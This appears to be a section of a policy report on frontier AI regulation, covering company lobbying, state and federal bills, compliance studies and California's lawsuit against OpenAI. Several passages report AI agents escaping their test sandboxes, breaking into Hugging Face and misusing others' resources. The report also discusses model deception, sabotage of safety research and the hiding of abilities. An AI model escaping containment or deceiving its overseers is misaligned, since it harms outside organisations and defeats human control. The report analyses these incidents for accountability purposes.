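### Who signed the EU's Code

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Kroet (2025). The signatories include Amazon, IBM and France's Mistral AI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

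Meta objected that the Code went beyond the AI Act and restricted innovation. But it joined a separate voluntary European code on labelling AI-generated content a few days after Google did, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*.

xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It therefore accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two lighter ones. One possible reason is that the safety chapter mostly concerns the company and the AI Office, while a copyright policy gives authors and publishers something to use against the company.

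Companies may have signed the EU code of practice without liking the rules. Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. It would also have let the attorney general sue a developer whose carelessness contributed to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after the legislature made many of them, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

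SB 53, which relies on published frameworks, met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it and Meta reacted favourably, as Representative Doris Matsui (2025) pointed out in a letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", but said little about the duties the law imposes.

Only months earlier, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws. According to The Verge Today, its proposal contained no national framework to replace them. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, said this confused him. If Congress had agreed, states would have lost their power to regulate AI models without federal rules taking over.

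OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for "light-touch" regulation that spring. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and other executives urged it to deal with the patchwork of state laws, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to add provisions to SB 53, including a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation. On 9 September 2026 it backed four more California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Two of them, on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, match SB 813 and AB 1405. The other two cover children's use of companion chatbots and screening against AI-enabled biological threats.

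OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the two audit bills. California's legislature must normally pass bills by 31 August in even-numbered years, so only the governor's decision remained when OpenAI endorsed them. By then SB 813 did not require any developer to hire a verification organisation. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is better evidence that the company has changed its mind, because the stronger law would impose a new duty on OpenAI itself.

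### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from Congress

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal transparency standard. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and make it illegal for them to lie about following the framework. California's SB 53 made much of this state law two months later.

Anthropic's next proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), went much further. It is written mainly for the US federal government, and the company says it is more confident about some parts than others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* for compulsory outside tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block models that failed, according to Coin Insider. Amodei compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration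 oversees aircraft.

The tests would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Applied (2026). That threshold matches the EU's for systemic risk and is a tenth of California's. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it falls outside all three state laws but would need outside tests under Anthropic's plan.

Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic would therefore accept preemption under some conditions, which depend largely on what it would consider rigorous.

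OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) came out a week earlier, on 3 June. It proposes a national framework based on what the state frontier laws have in common, and a stronger role for CAISI, the federal centre that tests models. CAISI's tests would become compulsory before the most capable models are released. But OpenAI argued that regulators should not decide whether a developer can deploy a model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026).

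Suppose government testers get the coding agent from the earlier example to exploit 17 of 40 programs, while its developer got it to exploit only 12. Under Amodei's plan, officials could keep the agent off the market until the developer improved its safeguards. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, the developer would learn the result but could still release the agent.

OpenAI's position has some merit, because tests of dangerous abilities are still immature and officials could hold up a safe model because of a bad test or for political reasons. But a formal power may be less arbitrary than the current arrangement. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on criteria it hasn't specified. A statute could make the criteria public, set a deadline for the decision and let the developer appeal.

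The blueprint received mixed reviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, wrote that it exceeded his expectations "a lot" but that the details of implementation would matter. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the blueprint reads like a list of obligations, when they have to be met in order and depend on steps it does not state. Its audits and comparable transparency reports are examples, because developers cannot publish comparable results until someone has decided which tests they should all run.

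OpenAI made a stronger appeal on 9 September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. The rules OpenAI wants would depend on what a model can do and apply mainly to a few large laboratories.

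OpenAI's September proposal includes "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. If passing these gates requires official approval, OpenAI has moved close to Anthropic's position since June, but the change is small if developers can still decide for themselves whether to deploy a model after testing it.

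That month, Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators, alongside Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI matched the commitment.

### How much of this is already law?

| Request | Company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Law in California; later in New York and Illinois |
| Incident reports | OpenAI | Law in the EU and California; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
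| Standards for auditors | OpenAI | Law in California, taking effect in stages from 2028 |
| Independent tests of models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Part of the EU's Code, with exceptions; no US law requires them |
| Monitoring during training and evaluation | OpenAI | No US state law requires it |
| Government tests before every major release | OpenAI | Voluntary in the United States; the European Commission can test individual models |
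| Power to block a model that fails its tests | Anthropic | No US equivalent; the Commission can demand withdrawal from the EU market |

Many of the requests would therefore change little for companies that already comply with California and EU rules. The Next Web described OpenAI's September list as close to the system that "Brussels has just agreed to thin out". The comparison is fair, but the EU left its requirements for frontier models unchanged.

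Mandatory tests before release and a power to block models would be new in the United States. ARI argues in a later analysis that no law or proposal yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That claim seems too strong for Anthropic's proposal, because a power to block models that fail an audit would set a minimum standard if the government wrote a demanding test.

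A federal law could replace stricter state rules. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode the other states' laws, Illinois would lose its yearly audit and New York its power to write new reporting rules. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane describes California, New York and Illinois as moving the country towards a common baseline. A baseline could be a minimum that states may exceed, but OpenAI also uses the term "national standard", which usually means one rule for everyone.

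The same problem divided opinion on the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft, according to Tech Policy Press. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

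Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Lobbying

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington from July to September 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic spent $2.11 million in those months and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to their filings, as reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026).

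The AI labs are increasing their lobbying spending much faster than the older companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years. Even so, Anthropic spent less in nine months ($5.64 million) than Meta spent in three.

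In Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. This is an exaggeration, and the article notes that some companies favour more oversight. Lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed, but not whether it supported or opposed them.

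Companies also lobby on many issues besides safety. Anthropic lobbied on issues including export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). OpenAI discussed copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models and antitrust protection for sharing information.

The requested antitrust exemption could improve safety or weaken competition. If one laboratory discovers how agents escape a common type of sandbox, its competitors should hear about it quickly. But a broad exemption could also let companies agree on prices or release dates. Congress could limit this risk by protecting only the exchange of safety information and requiring companies to keep records of it.

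Trade groups sometimes fight rules that their members don't oppose in their own names. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, testified against Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, and then asked for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill. A member may disagree with its trade group on a particular bill, so CCIA's opposition is only weak evidence of what Google or Meta wanted.

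### Money in the midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, both with money from the AI industry, spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter rules. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other supporters of AI safety |
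| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the vote. The success rates are not comparable because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

Both networks have received money from individuals, so their spending is not simply a company's own. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition restricts Anthropic's own money, but other donors may feel freer to give theirs to the campaigns.

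The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. When he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June. OpenAI has since praised the RAISE Act as a step towards a national standard, although its president helped to fund the campaign against Bores.

OpenAI's employees noticed the contradiction too. After strong protests from them, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

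Legislators behind other state laws did better. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, each won a House seat with Public First's help.

Only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races by late October. Sledge links this to public anger about data centres and jobs. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports a different explanation from Leading the Future, which considered primaries a better place to build a candidate's name recognition and influence their views on AI. Both explanations may be true, since a candidate in a close race has more to lose from unpopular supporters.

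Campaign spending did not guarantee agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

The source of the money is not always clear. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

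### Concern about risk or commercial interest?

Anthropic and OpenAI may support regulation because they are worried about their own models. They may also want one light national rule instead of several state laws, or rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves.

Anthropic's record is the best evidence of real concern about safety. The company wants the government to have a power it could use against Anthropic's own models, at a lower compute threshold than any US frontier law sets. Anthropic also doesn't want Congress to override state laws without offering something substantial in return. A company that wanted only lighter rules would have little reason to ask for any of this.

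OpenAI proposed mandatory federal tests in June 2026, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its request for a monitoring duty and its stronger appeal in September came after the break-in. The timing of these later requests could mean that OpenAI had learned from the accident, but also that it expected stricter laws and wanted to influence them.

OpenAI's earlier record supports the commercial reading. In 2025 it asked for preemption without federal safeguards. It began praising state frontier laws only after California passed one, when the realistic alternative to a national rule was a growing number of state rules.

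An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI may have asked for a stronger SB 53 partly to prevent a catastrophe. Critics suspect that large developers also want a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that they can easily meet but that keep smaller rivals out. If outside tests cost $5 million for each new model, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it on testing one model, while a laboratory with $20 million would spend 25%.

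The suspicion that AI companies want rules to keep new firms out fits some proposals better than others. OpenAI says its proposed rules should mainly affect a few large laboratories and spare startups, according to *OpenAI called on the US to introduce mandatory safety rules*. Such rules would do little to keep new firms out. Anthropic's lower threshold could affect smaller developers more. Congress could reduce the problem by subsidising tests for small laboratories, which would be better than exempting a dangerous model because its developer can't afford them.

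Large companies can also want rules that bind their rivals as well as themselves. If OpenAI pays for monitoring that adds 20% to the computing cost of some of its work, it is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't. A law that made both companies pay for monitoring would remove that disadvantage and make both safer, which would serve OpenAI's commercial interest as well as the public's.

Predictability is another plausible motive. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would find it easier to value a company whose next model had to pass a known test than one whose next model the government might block for unpublished reasons.

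The companies' response to Trahan's revised bill should show more about what they want, because the bill would combine stricter federal duties with floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws survive. A developer that mainly wants safer models could support that combination. If companies welcome the bill's audits but lobby to restore the ban on state laws, the case that commercial interests drive their positions will be much stronger.

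## Do companies keep to the laws and to their own promises?

No court or regulator has publicly found that a developer broke a frontier AI law. In most studies, researchers check documents to see whether a company's written policy contains what a rule requires, or whether the company has published evidence that it kept a promise. In the most thorough study of this kind, researchers found public evidence that 16 companies had kept about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Outsiders know much less about what happens inside the companies. The most detailed accusations so far are all against OpenAI.

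### Frameworks on paper

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published the safety framework they promised. Sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM has published only a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on devices.

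A company that hasn't published a framework may still have one. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which does not normally require signatories to publish their frameworks. Mistral could therefore have a framework that satisfies the Code but that the public can't check.

METR also compared the contents of the 12 published frameworks, most recently in December 2025, and set them beside the text of the Code and SB 53.

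| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as board oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security of the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

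The frameworks therefore overlapped considerably with the rules before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The gap in the last row matters most for the EU, because the Code's risk assessment depends on testers bringing out a model's full ability. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but its framework was one of the five that lacked this element. The company has since rewritten it, which may have closed the gap.

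A count like this gives weak promises the same weight as firm ones. xAI is among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but its framework at the time committed it to very little, because it described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

### How good are the frameworks?

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, tried to measure the quality of AI companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

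The scores were low. SaferAI's researchers accept that this may be natural for a young field, since industries such as aviation have had decades to develop their methods. Their more serious criticism is that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. For example, researchers can't check whether a company has kept a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards until someone defines the word.

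The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on more than their frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave the grades. The overall grade is the average of the grades for the six areas, three of which appear here.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
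|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future models, including how it monitors and controls models used internally.

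The reviewers had the relevant parts of the EU's Code and the three state laws, but only as background. They did not grade companies on compliance, so the grades, including xAI's F, do not show whether a company obeyed the law.

Some of the index's findings concern the difference between policy and conduct. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, so it could find that a model had crossed one and still release it as planned without breaking its own rules.

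The institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. A study of compliance would probably miss this, because a company that replaces a strict promise with a lenient one and keeps the lenient one still counts as compliant. Studies that repeat the same questions over several years, as the index does, are more likely to detect the change.

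The index has several weaknesses of its own:

- *The institute chose the indicators.* One asks whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another whether it answered the institute's own survey. Neither shows whether a company keeps its promises. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition.
- *The reviewers set their own weights.* Two experts could read the same evidence and give different grades because one cared more about, say, external tests. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.
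- *The reviewers have views.* One of the seven is the founder of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its framework. Averaging the grades limits any one person's influence.
- *It isn't a fully independent check on SaferAI.* The frameworks section uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although different people did the scoring. If SaferAI overlooked something in a framework, the index may have overlooked it too.

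The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. It also could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

The grades used evidence collected up to five weeks before OpenAI's agents began the July 2026 break-in that reached Hugging Face. OpenAI shared the highest grade for risk assessment, which covers tests of dangerous abilities but not whether a sandbox can contain an AI agent. It also shared the highest grade for existential safety, a D+. The D+ was a fair warning about the whole industry, but the ranking gave no reason to expect the accident at OpenAI in particular. Companies with lower grades may have had similar accidents that they did not notice.

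### The 2023 promises to the White House

The White House Accord is too recent for anyone to judge whether its signatories are keeping it. The closest precedent is the set of eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models, protect unreleased weights, share information about risks and mark AI-generated images and sound.

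*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 indicators, each in the commitments' own words. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

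The average score was 53%. Five of the six companies that later signed the Accord had made the 2023 commitments, and they averaged 71%.

| Accord signatory | Score on the 2023 commitments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 |

Companies' scores varied widely by subject. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the federal testing centre.

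The companies scored lowest on security of the model weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 66.7%, and if the remaining two companies each got one point out of three, the average for all 16 would be 16.7%.

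These scores can be too low. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without leaving public evidence. OpenAI lost a point because the researchers found no public sign of a programme to detect insider threats, but it may well have had one and kept it private for security. Still, for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping attackers.

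The scores can also be too high. Many companies passed the test on marking images and sound only because they made no models that produce them. Among the eight that made such models, the average fell to 84%. The researchers also gave points for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A document that describes a security programme also doesn't prove that the programme works.

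The study can't show that the promises changed anybody's behaviour. Every company published its models' capabilities, for example, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. This could be because the forum helps its members keep their promises, or equally because the companies that join already have large safety teams.

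Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments more than the companies, because the White House created no way to monitor them. They recommend that future promises be precise, fit each company's business and require public evidence, such as a report six months later. If the Accord had required such a report, the first ones would be due on 29 March 2027.

Researchers repeating this exercise for the Accord could check whether each signatory had announced an auditor and a board committee. They could not check what the auditor found or whether the company fixed any problems unless the company published this. A signatory could therefore score 100% even if its safeguards failed every test. Signatories could solve much of this problem themselves by publishing a summary of each audit, as Illinois will require from 2028.

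### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of SB 53.

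OpenAI had safeguards against malicious users. According to its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release that OpenAI also reserved some advanced capabilities for trusted users.

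The complaint was about the separate danger that the model itself might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against this for any model with High cyber risk, but that OpenAI did not appear to have used them.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card it published with the model. It was confident it had complied with SB 53.

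#### What did the framework require?

OpenAI's reading makes sense given the rule's purpose. A model that loses track of its task after a few minutes has little chance of carrying out a long plan against its developer, even if it is good at hacking. A company might reasonably save its most expensive safeguards for models that can both hack well and stay on task for long periods.

But OpenAI published this reading on the same day it released the model that benefited from it. Since SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, OpenAI could have added a sentence about autonomy before the release and avoided the dispute. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

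Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for companies' frameworks. One would be useful, because without it a company can benefit from writing vaguely and later choosing the meaning that suits it.

#### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, and that the model's less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

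OpenAI handled uncertainty about GPT‑5.3‑Codex's cyber abilities and its autonomy differently. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High cyber threshold, but it applied the matching safeguards anyway. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, yet did not apply the extra safeguards there. OpenAI may have had a good reason, for example if the indirect tests showed that the model was nowhere near the level of concern. Without one, caution should have led it to apply the safeguards in both cases.

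#### What California did

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No action on this complaint has become public since.

A lawsuit would be difficult to win. The state would have to persuade a judge to accept its reading of OpenAI's document over OpenAI's own. It could also accuse OpenAI of making a misleading statement about compliance, but OpenAI could rely on SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The possible penalty is also small. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Reports of fines in the millions assume a court would find several violations.

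The Midas Project's argument about procedure is stronger than its argument about danger. Nobody has shown that the missing safeguards led to any harm, but OpenAI should have settled what a safety rule meant before it had to apply it. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more of companies than following their own plan and being honest about it.

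### California's case against OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in led to a similar argument about a more capable model. In July, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that an OpenAI model involved seemed to have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI did not call any model Critical until September, when it confirmed that rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the break-in.

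The public facts don't settle this. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, but the first test for Critical involves many well-protected systems. Hundreds of agents working together for days may come closer to meeting the second test, depending on what counts as a new kind of attack. OpenAI has the records that could be used to answer the question, and it also decides the rating.

The state has since sought such records. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the break-in and other cyber incidents. He added that the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents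 involving its AI models*).

Bonta sued on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI:

- assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure sandboxes and monitored them closely, while its actual environment was flawed and poorly supervised;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources;
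- "failed to comply with its own internal policies";
- told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

The title page of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that these laws allow remedies beyond SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

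OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also cites the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their models, which gives some support to the first objection. But that objection doesn't address the claim that OpenAI described its tests as safer than they were.

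No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI's written policies were a poor guide to what it did, and researchers who scored only public documents could not have discovered this. In a lawsuit, the state can demand test logs and internal messages and question staff under oath. A judge could then compare what OpenAI promised with what its engineers did in the weeks before the attack.
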